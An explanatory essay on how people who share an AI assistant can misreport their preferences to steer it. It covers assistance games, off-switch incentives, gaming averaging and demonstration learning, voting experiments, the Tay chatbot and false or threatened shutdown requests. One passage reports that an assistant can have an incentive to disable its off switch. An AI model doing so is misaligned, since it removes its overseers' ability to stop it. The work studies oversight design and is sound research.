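# Strategic misreporting by people who share one AI assistant

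## The model of one assistant serving several people

Strategic misreporting means giving a group decision procedure false information about one's wishes to get a better outcome. Voters do it when they abandon a favourite candidate who cannot win, and bidders do it when they understate what a painting is worth to them. An AI assistant creates the same opportunity when it acts on behalf of two or more people, called its *principals*, based on what it infers about their wishes. A principal can overstate how much a result matters, hide a preference, invent one, or ask for a shutdown that would hurt the rest of the group.

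Developers have mostly built assistants for a single user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data, which puts every instruction under one user role, and to the training objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs, typically reduces those comparisons to one score. Teams now share these assistants, and the software usually pastes everybody's messages into the one user slot, even though a chief executive may want a project halted while an engineer wants it continued. The theory also began with one person, and the case of several is easiest to understand from there.

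### One person and a shared payoff

An *assistance game* is a model in which an assistant tries to maximise a person's payoff without knowing at first what that payoff is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition, and the game is also known by that title. At every step, the two players, a human and a robot, see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values and has to learn the rest from what the human does. The human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, because both receive more reward when the robot's estimate improves.

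In their example, a human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would infer a marked taste for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. Making one of each loses the human 0.02 in the first round but gains 4.1 from the robot's batch. Over both rounds, two staples bring 92(1 − θ) and one of each brings 51, so the human should switch from two staples to one of each at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The best way to teach the robot therefore differs from how the person would act alone.

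Researchers still use the one-person model. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales it to an environment with about 10^400 possible reward parameters. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human's preferences may change from round to round, but the human and the assistant still share one reward.

### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, boil the relationship down to a single decision. The assistant is considering an action worth u to the human. It does not know u and has only a probability distribution over it. Switching off is worth 0. The assistant has three moves:

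- act at once, bypassing the human, for an expected payoff of E[u];
- switch itself off, for 0;
- announce the action and wait, leaving the human to allow it or press the switch.

Without asking, the best the assistant can do is max(E[u], 0). Now suppose the human is rational and knows u. Such a human allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. In every possible case max(u, 0) is at least u and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[u] and at least 0, which gives

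E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

The inequality is strict whenever the assistant assigns nonzero probability both to u being positive and to u being negative. This is the simplest form of *deference*, in which the assistant follows the person's request rather than its own estimate.

In an illustrative case, u is 4 with probability 3/4 and −8 with probability 1/4. Acting at once has an expected value of 3 − 2 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 3, because the human allows the action when u is 4 and blocks it when u is −8. An assistant whose only objective is the human's payoff therefore gains 2 by leaving the off switch alone and waiting instead of acting at once.

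The result depends heavily on how reliably the human chooses. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the value of u, waiting is worth 3 − 5e and beats acting as long as e is below 0.4. If the assistant is surer, with probability 0.99 on the good case, acting is worth 3.88 and waiting is worth 3.96 − 4.04e, so an error rate of 2% is enough to make acting better. These calculations assume that errors are equally likely at all stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model in which mistakes are more common when little is at stake. They illustrate the dependence on the human with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch.

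An assistant's incentive to defer to a human depends on the human's knowledge as well as their rationality. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an assistant who each see only part of the situation. The assistant can then have an incentive to disable the off switch even when the human is perfectly rational. Deferring is always safe for the assistant's objective when the human is both rational and fully informed.

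### Why one person has no reason to lie

In the off-switch game, the human only presses a switch. Real users also tell the assistant things beforehand, and those reports could be false. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the reports to the model. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, and another player acts on it. Here the human's private information is a utility function, which gives each option a number for how good it is. The message is a list of choices between pairs of options, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot estimates the utility function from that list. It then compares a new option x with the status quo o, and adopts x, keeps o, or hands the decision back to the human. The robot's payoff is the human's utility from the outcome.

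Their proposition is that the honest message, the one that matches the human's actual utility function, is always the human's best choice. The proof is short. If the robot hands the decision back, the human chooses and the earlier message has no effect. If the robot decides alone, it picks whichever of x and o has the higher estimated utility, so a false message that reverses the estimate makes it pick the option the human likes less.

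This result depends on several assumptions. The robot's objective must be only the human's payoff. Both sides must start from the same known prior over possible preferences, which Benavoli and colleagues call unlikely in real applications. Sending messages must not reduce the payoff, and there must be only one round. The human's choices must also be free of random noise. Someone who knows in advance that noise will lead them to favour the worse option when they choose could want the robot to share the mistake. Benavoli and colleagues set this case aside, arguing that misleading the robot in this way would not benefit the human over repeated interactions, but they leave the proof for later.

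The proof also covers slightly less than the proposition. It shows that misleading the robot about x and o lowers the human's payoff, but not that an honest message never misleads. A short list of honest choices can easily leave the robot with the wrong ranking, which a slanted answer would correct. In the office supplies example, a robot that takes demonstrations at face value will conclude from one paperclip and one staple that θ is exactly 0.5. When θ is actually 0.49, the human is better off for the robot's mistake, but so is the robot, by the same amount, because they share one payoff. In general, a lone principal cannot gain by steering the assistant towards something worse by the assistant's own objective, so deception is pointless even where literal accuracy is not quite optimal.

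The argument does not carry over to a second person with different wishes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, repeat the proposition to answer the worry that humans may lie to AI. They grant that deception may well arise with more humans or more AIs, and leave the matter to future work.

### Several people and no shared payoff

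*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2020) set out a model of one assistant serving several people, and a second paper with the same main title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, December 2020) developed it. In a *multi-principal assistance game* there are N people, and person i has a private reward function Rᵢ that the assistant does not know. The assistant tries to maximise an aggregate W(R₁, …, R_N), such as the sum of everybody's rewards or the reward of whoever does worst. *Social welfare* here means the sum, unless another aggregate is named.

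Each person chooses what to report or demonstrate so as to maximise Rᵢ alone. When N = 1, the aggregate is R₁, so the person and the assistant have the same objective, but when N is 2 or more, their objectives generally differ. Fickinger and colleagues describe this game as "no longer fully cooperative", and the proof of honesty fails because its first assumption does not hold.

In a simple example, Ana, Ben and Chloe use a scheduling agent to choose between a morning and an afternoon meeting. The agent asks each of them to divide ten points between the two slots according to how much each slot is worth to them. Their true values are as follows.

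| Slot | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 6 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| Afternoon | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

If everyone is honest, the agent books the afternoon, which has the higher sum and also gives the worst-off person more. Ana gets 4. If Ana instead reports 10 for the morning and 0 for the afternoon, the reported sums become 18 and 12, the agent books the morning, and Ana gets 6. True social welfare drops from 16 to 14, and Ben bears the loss. The other aggregate also selects the morning, because the lowest values under Ana's false report are 2 for the morning and 0 for the afternoon. If Ana were the agent's only principal, she would get the morning by honestly reporting 6 and 4.

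The agent in this example correctly maximises the aggregate its designers chose, given the evidence it has. But adding up payoffs requires knowing how much each person cares, on a common scale, and behaviour reveals that poorly. Benavoli and colleagues point out that choices between options determine a utility function only up to rescalings that keep the order the same. The order is enough when one person is choosing between two slots, but with three people the outcome can depend on the sizes of their payoffs, which the assistant has to learn from people who gain by inflating them. In one of their models, Fickinger and colleagues give every person the same total reward, much like the ten points here. A fixed budget stops Ana from claiming that the morning is worth a thousand, but it doesn't prevent the lie in the example, which stayed within the budget.

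Existing tests of multi-user assistants mostly leave out strategic misreporting. Yang and colleagues define the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and access to information. They test 26 language models on cases where the experimenters set the weights and utilities instead of eliciting them from users. In their meeting-scheduling test, an assistant succeeds if the final time satisfies the constraints that the required attendees *stated*. This is a sensible test of coordination, but in an office the same standard would let a required attendee rule out afternoons by saying "I can't do afternoons", whether or not it was true. Yang and colleagues also suggest that a model with no explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour whoever writes most assertively, which would reward a cruder kind of exaggeration.

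The value of an off switch also changes when several people share the assistant. The comparison of E[max(u, 0)] with max(E[u], 0) assumed that the assistant and the person at the switch have the same payoff u. If Ana holds the switch, she will press it when the action is bad for her, so waiting for her can be worse for the group than acting on an estimate.

A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other people do. A rule is *strategyproof* if honest reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone. This standard is demanding, but a designer would like to meet it because people can then report honestly without guessing what their colleagues will say. The scheduling agent's rule is not strategyproof, since Ana does better by lying when the others are honest.

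A plain majority vote between the two slots is strategyproof, because a false vote can never help the voter's preferred slot win. But the vote doesn't count how strongly Ben feels, so the morning wins two to one and the team gets 14 points when 16 were available. Strategyproofness is much harder to achieve with three or more slots. If every slot can win and people may rank them in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that only dictatorial rules are strategyproof.

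## How exaggerating a preference changes what the assistant does

Averaging is about the simplest way for an assistant to combine several people's wishes, and it makes the effect of exaggeration easy to see. Suppose the assistant that Ana, Ben and Chloe share also controls the office lights, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ana wants 20, Ben wants 30 and Chloe wants 70, and each is happier the closer the setting is to that number. The assistant asks each person for a number and sets the lights to the average, which is 40 if everyone reports honestly.

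Ben can do better than that. Three reports average 30 when they add up to 90, and Ana's 20 and Chloe's 70 already do, so Ben reports 0 and gets exactly 30. In general, someone who wants the result t, in a group of N people where the others' reports add up to S, should report

N·t − S

or, if that number is off the scale, the nearest end of the scale. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, give the same rule in a form that also covers people with unequal weights.

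Ana and Chloe can do the same calculation. The three stop adjusting their reports when Ana and Ben report 0 and Chloe reports 100, which sets the lights to 33.3. These reports form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own report.

| Person | Wants | Others' reports add up to | N·t − S | Reports | Result if this person alone were honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
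| Ana | 20 | 100 | −40 | 0 | 40 |
| Ben | 30 | 100 | −10 | 0 | 43.3 |
| Chloe | 70 | 0 | 210 | 100 | 23.3 |

Chloe ends up worse off than if everyone had been honest, but she still has to exaggerate, because if she honestly reported 70 while the other two reported zero, the assistant would lower the lights to 23.3.

Renault and Trannoy show that averaging has exactly one equilibrium result. With equal weights, it is the middle value among the N people's ideals and the N − 1 points that divide the scale into N equal parts. Here those values are 20, 30, 33.3, 66.7 and 70, so the result is 33.3.

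The assistant learns very little from such reports. If Chloe wanted 40, honest reports would average 30, and if she wanted 100, they would average 50. In both cases the equilibrium reports are 0, 0 and 100, so the assistant sets the lights to 33.3 and can tell only whether each person wants them above or below that level.

Whether exaggeration hurts the group as a whole depends on how payoffs fall with distance. If each person loses one unit per point of distance, the three of them lose 60 units in total when they report honestly and only 53.3 in equilibrium, so exaggeration happens to help. But a designer who wanted to minimise that total wouldn't have chosen the average. The average is the best setting when each person's loss grows with the square of the distance, and by that measure the total loss rises from 1,400 to about 1,533.

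Large lies don't always move the result much, because they can offset one another. If five people want 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85, their honest average is 39. In equilibrium three of them report 0 and two report 100, which averages 40. Renault and Trannoy show that if the honest average is μ on a scale from 0 to 1, the equilibrium lies between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ. They put the largest possible gap between the two results at about 0.21, when μ is one half, but their bounds allow 0.25. That gap occurs if half the group wants the lights at 0 and the other half wants them at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The honest average is 25, but the second half reports 100 and gets the 50 it wants. People with central ideals have the most to gain from averaging, since they have the most room to exaggerate.

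### Exaggerated demonstrations

An assistant often infers what users want from what they do, since users don't usually state their preferences as numbers. A user who wants to mislead it then has to act as if they had different preferences. In a December 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues showed that users can use almost the same calculation to mislead a common family of methods for learning from demonstrations.

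These methods summarise a demonstration τ by its *feature counts* φ(τ), a list of how much of each relevant thing it contains. For a cleaning robot, the counts might be the minutes spent on each part of the office. The assistant assumes that people value the features at fixed rates ω and that they are more likely to give demonstrations of higher value, with probability proportional to e^(φ(τ)·ω). It pools the demonstrations of all N people as if one person had given them, and looks for the ω that makes the pool most likely. Setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero shows that, at the best ω, the behaviour the model predicts has the same feature counts on average as the demonstrations:

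E[φ] = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N

This is why the methods go by the name of *feature matching*. The right-hand side is an average, so each person is back at the light switch, with a list of numbers in place of one. Let φ*ᵢ be the feature counts of the behaviour that person i would most like to see from the assistant. The best demonstration for person i is the one whose counts come closest to

N·φ*ᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} φ(τⱼ)

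which is N times the person's own target minus everything the others showed.

Suppose Ana and Ben each clean for 40 minutes while the robot watches. Ana wants it to spend 30 minutes on the desks and 10 on the kitchen, and Ben has shown it 10 and 30. If Ana demonstrates honestly, the robot aims for 20 and 20. By the formula, Ana's best demonstration would be 50 minutes on the desks and −10 on the kitchen. That is impossible, so the nearest option is to spend all 40 minutes on the desks, even though she wants the kitchen cleaned too. The robot then aims for 25 and 15, which is closer to what she wants than the result of demonstrating honestly.

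### Why the best lie is easy to compute

A demonstration has to be physically possible, but there may still be a huge number to choose from. On a grid of 30 cells, with five possible moves at each of 40 steps, there are 5^40 sequences of moves, or about 9 × 10^27. Researchers who study voting have hoped that this kind of difficulty might protect a voting rule from manipulation, since people may as well be honest if finding a lie that benefits them takes an impractical amount of computation.

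For feature matching, Fickinger and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by working with the probability that the person is in each cell and makes each move at each step, instead of listing paths. On the grid just described, that takes 30 × 5 × 40 = 6,000 numbers. These must agree with the starting position, and the probability of arriving in a cell at one step must equal the probability of leaving it at the next. These constraints are linear, and so are the feature counts. The task is then to minimise a squared distance under linear constraints, a standard problem that computers solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The moves can then be read directly from the solution.

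The solution gives probabilities, so the best answer may be a mixture of several paths, and a single path drawn from the mixture can miss the target. The program also minimises the distance to a list of feature counts, which is only a proxy for what the person gets. Matching the counts describes an assistant that acts with the same randomness the model attributes to people, and an assistant that maximises the learned reward can behave differently. Fickinger and colleagues therefore call their solver heuristic and its answers approximate in their July 2020 paper. The liar also has to know the learning method and what the others demonstrated.

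The difficulty of finding a perfect lie offers poor protection, because in this setting an ordinary solver can find a nearly perfect one in a very short time. The proof covers only feature matching, so another learning method might be harder to game, but its designer would have to show that.

### Honest with one partner and not with another

The July paper tests the solver on a simulated 5-by-6 grid whose cells differ in three features. Each path lasts 40 steps. Two simulated people each give the robot one demonstration, and the robot pools them, infers a single reward and acts on it. The experiment varies the first person's weights on the three features but keeps the second person's at (0.9, 1, 0), so the second person likes the first two features almost equally and doesn't care about the third.

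When the partner's weights are (1, 0, 0), the second person does best by honestly demonstrating the path that is best in its own right. If the weights are (0, 0, 1) instead, the solver finds a different path that gives the second person a better result.

The weights may explain this. The first partner pulls the robot towards a feature that the second person values at 0.9. If each cell carries one feature, this person loses 0.1 for every step the robot spends on the first feature instead of the second, or 4 units over all 40 steps. Steering the robot can therefore gain them little, and it means giving up some reward while demonstrating, which the solver's objective also counts. (A later section discusses deliberately increasing this loss as a remedy.) The second partner pulls the robot towards a feature that is worth nothing to the second person, who then loses 1 per step, or up to 40 in all.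 A detour while demonstrating can therefore give up much more reward and still be worthwhile.

This is one tiny world with two pairings and no human participants, so it can't show how often lying would help in practice. It does show that honesty is not a dominant strategy, because the same person, with the same wishes, does better by being honest with one colleague and dishonest with another. This also fits the lights example, where the incentive to exaggerate came from disagreement. A team whose members want nearly the same thing can probably use a manipulable assistant without much trouble.

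### What people do when their votes are averaged

The solver had all the information it needed, which office workers won't have. Laboratory experiments on voting by average give a better idea of what people can achieve without a solver.

Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, tested whether participants would reveal the preferences the experimenters had given them when the group's choice was the average of their votes. Theory had made conflicting predictions about how much people would misreport. Renault and Trannoy report that the experiment found no strong misrepresentation and that the results fell between the honest and the strategic prediction, but Puppe and Rollmann cite it as agreeing with their own later experiment, in which people did vote for the extremes.

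Two larger experiments give clearer evidence. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) opens with a problem much like the one above, in which colleagues choose an office temperature. It cites Francis Galton's 1907 complaint that averaging gives power to cranks "in proportion to their crankiness". The researchers had 135 University of Cyprus students vote in a laboratory, in groups of five, for 80 rounds. Each participant received an ideal point between 1 and 100, voted for a number in the same range, and earned 100 points minus the distance between the group's result and that ideal. Everyone could see the others' ideals, and their votes as they came in.

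Of these students, 45 voted under the plain average. Most of their votes were at the ends of the scale, and the typical vote was about 20 points away from the voter's true ideal. On average, group results were 4.63 points from the equilibrium and 8.45 points from the honest result. In a regression of the results on both predictions, the equilibrium got 77% of the weight and the honest outcome 23%, so some honesty or slowness to adjust remained. The experimenters chose combinations of ideals for which the voting rules being compared would give different results, so these distances may not carry over to a random group of colleagues.

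In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) gave 120 people a harder task. Participants, also in groups of five, divided 100 units of money among three projects, and for half of them the result was the average of their group's votes. Only 5.7% of the votes under the average were honest, excluding the one role in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy. About 36% matched the equilibrium strategy exactly, and 49% came within a tenth of it. None of the 288 group results matched what honest voting would have produced.

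Participants learned to do this quickly. In the rounds where they knew nothing about the others' wishes, 21% voted honestly the first time and only 2% the fifth time. They didn't need to know much. Under a plain average, a person can work out what the others reported from the last result and their own last vote. If the last vote was r and it produced the result y, the best next report is

r + N·(t − y)

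as long as the others stay put. After the honest round with the lights, Ben would compute 30 + 3 × (30 − 40) = 0, which is the right answer, without ever seeing what Ana or Chloe had said. In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, 47% of the votes after the first round were best responses of this kind to the round before. People who use the same assistant every day get this feedback for free.

Difficulty made some difference. In one of the four sets of preferences, two of the five people had to back a project other than their favourite to play the equilibrium, and the share of exact equilibrium votes fell to 11%. People still misreported, but less skilfully, and poorly chosen misreports can hurt everyone. When participants had full information about each other, about 35% of the results under the average rule were wasteful, meaning that another split would have made somebody better off and nobody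 worse off.

### Dropping the extreme reports

Louis and colleagues show that discarding the highest and lowest reports before averaging, as some sports do with judges' scores, removes much less of the incentive to exaggerate than it seems to. In the example above, five people wanted 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85. If the top two both report 100, the assistant discards only one of those reports, and the other still raises the average. The equilibrium reports are still 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, and the trimmed average is 33.3.

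Another 45 of their students voted under this rule. The typical vote was 19.5 points from the voter's ideal, against 20.3 under the plain average, a difference that could easily be chance. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the published version of the study, reaches the same conclusion, that people keep polarising unless the trimming is as heavy as it can be, which leaves only the median report. A later section discusses the median as a remedy.

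Trimming looks more effective in evidence from outside the laboratory. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 scores that judges gave in freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow. Until the 2018/19 season, a run's score was the plain average of five judges' marks out of 100. After that, panels had six or seven judges and the organisers dropped the highest and lowest marks. Under the plain average, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.365 points more than the other judges gave for the same run. With trimming, the bonus was 0.125, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The drop in the bonus is not statistically significant in the full data, but it is in the men's finals, where the bonus had been largest. The larger panels can account for at most a fifth of the original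 bias. From about the same time, an automatic alert also flagged marks far out of line, so trimming may not explain the whole drop.

The bias was small even before the change. A bonus of 0.365 from one judge in five moves a skier's score by about 0.07 points. By contrast, the students in Cyprus routinely voted at the end of the scale, even though everyone in the group could see both their ideals and their votes. But those students were anonymous and changed groups every round. The judges gave marks under their own names, a head judge reviewed the marks, and a judge who was often out of line could reasonably worry about future appointments. The judges were also supposed to assess performance, while the students were paid to prefer a particular outcome. An assistant that asks people what they want is closer to the student experiment, especially if it keeps the answers private.

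### The Tay chatbot

Fickinger and colleagues give one real example of users steering an AI system this way. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn conversation from the people who wrote to it. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had taught it to mix racist comments into its replies.

Fickinger and colleagues see several failures in the Tay episode. The people supplying the training material knew that a system was learning from them and that they could manipulate it. Microsoft wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, while the users mostly wanted to be entertained. The users also disagreed with each other, since only some of them wanted offensive entertainment. The pranksters got their way by sending extremely racist messages, and by sending many of them. Fickinger and colleagues compare the extreme messages to the oversized demonstrations in their formula, because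 in both cases a minority shifts a compromise by going far beyond it.

The comparison with Tay holds for the mechanism, but less well for the people. The pranksters were hardly Tay's principals, since Microsoft didn't build it to serve them, and it is unclear that they misreported anything. Chloe wants 70 and says 100, but a prankster who wanted Tay to be as offensive as possible, and wrote to it accordingly, was reporting a real preference. To call that exaggeration, we would have to know that the prankster would have been content with something milder. The sheer number of messages exploited a separate weakness. Microsoft could have reduced it by giving each account the same total weight, but equal weights don't stop Chloe from exaggerating. Tay is better evidence that a learning system is easy to manipulate when it takes its input at face value than that colleagues will lie to a shared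 assistant.

Fickinger and colleagues also say that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had read from people's work accounts instead of anonymous ones, because profanity has worse consequences for people who use it under their own names. They state this confidently, though nobody has tested it. The evidence from ski judges gives it some support, but asking for slightly dimmer lights than one wants is not embarrassing the way posting a racist message from a work account is.

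## How a false shutdown request can pay

Office lights can be set to any level between off and full, so an exaggerated report usually shifts them by some amount. A shutdown decision has only two outcomes, so an exaggeration either changes nothing or reverses the decision. Suppose the assistant that Ana, Ben and Chloe share is moving the team's files to a new storage system, and Chloe asks it to stop. The numbers in the examples about this team are illustrative.

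### Adding up how much people care

The assistant asks each person how much finishing the move is worth compared with stopping, which counts as 0. Like the robot in the games that Fickinger and colleagues describe, it decides by the sum of the answers, and it continues if the sum is more than 0. Finishing is worth 4 to Ana, 3 to Ben and −5 to Chloe, because she would have to rebuild all her folders. If everyone is honest, the sum is 2 and the assistant continues.

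If Chloe reports −8 instead, the sum is −1 and the assistant shuts down. Any report below −7 would have worked. She gets 0 rather than −5, but Ana and Ben lose the 7 that the move was worth to them, so the group loses 2. The false report makes Chloe *pivotal*, meaning her report changes the collective decision. A later section works out a payment that would take away her gain.

Supporters of the move can also overstate their gains and block a justified shutdown request. Suppose Chloe really would lose 9. The honest sum is then −2, and the assistant should stop. If Ana reports a gain of 7 instead of 4, the sum rises to 1 and the assistant continues.

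| Case | Ana reports | Ben reports | Chloe reports | Sum | Decision | True social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe would lose 5, all honest | 4 | 3 | −5 | 2 | Continue | 2 |
| Chloe would lose 5 but exaggerates | 4 | 3 | −8 | −1 | Shut down | 0 |
| Chloe would lose 9, all honest | 4 | 3 | −9 | −2 | Shut down | 0 |
| Chloe would lose 9, Ana exaggerates | 7 | 3 | −9 | 1 | Continue | −2 |

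Lying is easier here than in the lights example, where the best report depended on what the others had said and too large an exaggeration could overshoot. When there are only two possible outcomes, exaggerating in favor of one can only help it, so a person can lie effectively without knowing what the others reported.

If the scale runs from −10 to 10, Ana and Ben will both report 10 and Chloe will report −10. The sum is 10, so the assistant continues even if Chloe would lose 9. Because everyone exaggerates to the limit, the sum reflects only how many people are on each side, and a yes-or-no vote would give the same result. Such a vote also gives nobody a reason to lie, as the next section explains. If the scale has no limits, the reports never settle, because the losing side can always report a more extreme number.

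### Voting for a shutdown that nobody wants

Chloe wanted the shutdown she asked for, but when there are three or more options, people can also gain by supporting a shutdown they would hate.

Suppose the assistant could also scale back by moving only the team's archive, and a fourth colleague, David, joins the decision. Everyone ranks the three options, and the assistant applies a *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in every ranking, here 2 for first, 1 for second and 0 for last. Ana and Ben prefer continuing, then scaling back, then shutting down. Chloe and David prefer scaling back, then continuing, then shutting down. If everyone ranks honestly, continuing and scaling back get 6 points each and shutting down gets none, so the assistant picks one of the top two at random.

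Now Ana falsely ranks shutting down second and scaling back last. Continuing still has 6 points, but scaling back has only 5, so Ana's favourite wins outright. She doesn't want a shutdown and ranks it second only to lower the rival plan's score. *Electoral Systems Used around the World* (2016) gives the same move as its example of tactical voting under the Borda count: a voter ranks her favourite's main rival below a candidate with no realistic chance of winning. This is usually called *burying*.

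Burying becomes more powerful as the number of options grows, according to *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018). With c options, a voter who honestly ranks X just above Y gives X a one-point lead over Y. By ranking X first and Y last, the same voter can give X a lead of c − 1 points, which has the same effect as adding c − 2 honest voters who rank X just above Y. That is one extra voter with three options and eight with ten. An assistant that offers its principals many plans therefore makes this lie more effective, even if nobody likes most of the plans.

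Ana's colleagues can bury her favourite in return.

| Who buries the rival plan | Continue | Scale back | Shut down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 6 | 0 | Continue or scale back, at random |
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 1 | Continue |
| Ana and Chloe | 5 | 5 | 2 | Continue or scale back, at random |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe | 5 | 4 | 3 | Continue |
| All four | 4 | 4 | 4 | Any of the three, at random |

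If all four do it, the assistant has a one in three chance of shutting down, although that is the outcome all four like least.

It might seem that somebody would notice the danger and go back to an honest ranking. Whether this pays depends on how good the second choice is. Let each person's first choice be worth 1, the second choice b and a shutdown 0. The three-way tie is then worth (1 + b)/3 on average. If Ana alone returns to her honest ranking, scaling back gets 5 points, continuing 4 and shutting down 3, so Ana gets b. None of the other rankings she could submit gives her more than that. She therefore does best to keep lying if

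(1 + b)/3 ≥ b, or b ≤ 1/2.

The other three people face the same choice, so the four false rankings are an equilibrium when the second choice is worth at most half as much as the first. All four would have preferred that everyone rank honestly, which would have given each an expected payoff of (1 + b)/2, where the first choice is worth 1 and the second is worth b. When b is one half, the false rankings lower each person's expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.5.

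There are other equilibria. In one, Chloe and David bury continuing while Ana and Ben stay honest. Scaling back then wins by 6 points to 4, and neither Ana nor Ben can change that alone. But when b is at most one half, Ana never does worse by burying, and sometimes does better, as long as her colleagues choose between their own honest and burying rankings. When b is above one half, all four would rather give in than risk the shutdown, though each would prefer somebody on the opposite side to give in.

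The random tie-break is part of the problem here, and a rule that shutdown loses all ties would remove the risk in this case. That rule would not help in the following example, adapted to the four colleagues from *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2013). Ana and Ben have the same wishes as before. Chloe now prefers scaling back, then shutting down, then continuing, and David prefers shutting down, then scaling back, then continuing. Ties go to continuing first, then scaling back. With honest rankings, scaling back wins with 5 points. If only Ana moves scaling back to last place, all three options have 4 points and continuing, her favorite, wins the tie. But if Ben does the same, shutting down wins with 5 points, against 4 for continuing and 3 for scaling back, so Ana and Ben both get their worst outcome even though they want the same thing.

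Slinko and White call this *strategic overshooting*. This risk gives a cautious person some reason to be honest, particularly one who can't coordinate with like-minded colleagues. But a designer can't rely on that caution. Slinko and White also prove that if at least three options can win under a rule, and the rule doesn't simply follow one fixed person, then there are situations where somebody can gain from a lie without risking overshooting. Their proof assumes that people with different preferences vote honestly.

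### Shutdown as a threat

Ana's trick works best if nobody knows about it, whereas a threat has to be public because its purpose is to make the others give way before anyone has to carry it out.

Suppose the assistant obeys a shutdown request from any of its three principals, and the options have these values.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
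| Scale back | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chloe announces that she will ask for a shutdown unless the others agree to scale back. If Ana and Ben believe her, they expect 2 from scaling back and 0 from a shutdown, so they agree. Chloe gains 3 and the group loses 3.

Chloe's threat is weak because carrying it out would hurt her too. If the others refuse, she gets 2 by letting the assistant continue and 0 by shutting it down, so she should let it continue. To make the threat convincing, she has to falsely claim that continuing would be worse for her than a shutdown. Let p be the probability that Ana gives to this claim being true. If Ana refuses, she gets 0 if the claim is true, because Chloe will shut the assistant down, and 5 if it is false. Refusing is therefore worth 5(1 − p) to her on average, while agreeing is worth 2. Ana should agree if p is above 0.6, so Chloe can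 succeed without fully convincing her.

The assistant's design can strengthen such a threat. If it accepts conditional instructions, Chloe can tell it to shut down automatically unless the others choose to scale back. She then can't change her mind, so Ana and Ben have to give way even if they know she would dislike a shutdown. Letting people withdraw a request at any time removes this commitment. Slinko and White mention studies from the 1970s and 1980 of how voters might answer one threat with another. Ana could do so here by telling the assistant to shut down if the group *does* scale back. With both instructions, either plan would trigger a shutdown.

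*Trilemma* (2026) offers a little evidence of how AI agents react when they suspect a bluff. Its agents negotiate with one another on behalf of individual employees. One agent, running on a DeepSeek model, considered in its written reasoning whether a colleague's refusal was "a strategic bid" and she was "just playing chicken". It concluded that the answer made no difference from the group's point of view, and accepted the refusal. Another agent, running on Kimi K3, suspected a colleague of making up a ruling to get her way, and demanded that the two people involved let a coin toss decide. Neither case involved a shutdown, and two excerpts can't show how common such suspicions are. Either response could go wrong, because accepting every refusal rewards bluffing, and a coin toss could force somebody into something she had good reason to refuse.

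### Dislike and danger in the same request

People also ask for a shutdown because they have noticed a problem. Such a request gives evidence about the world as well as expressing a preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this in the original off-switch game, where the robot treats a switch press as information. They note that a human may know an action would be disastrous when the robot doesn't. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cautions that a shutdown request indicates that stopping is best, but may not when the person has only partial information.

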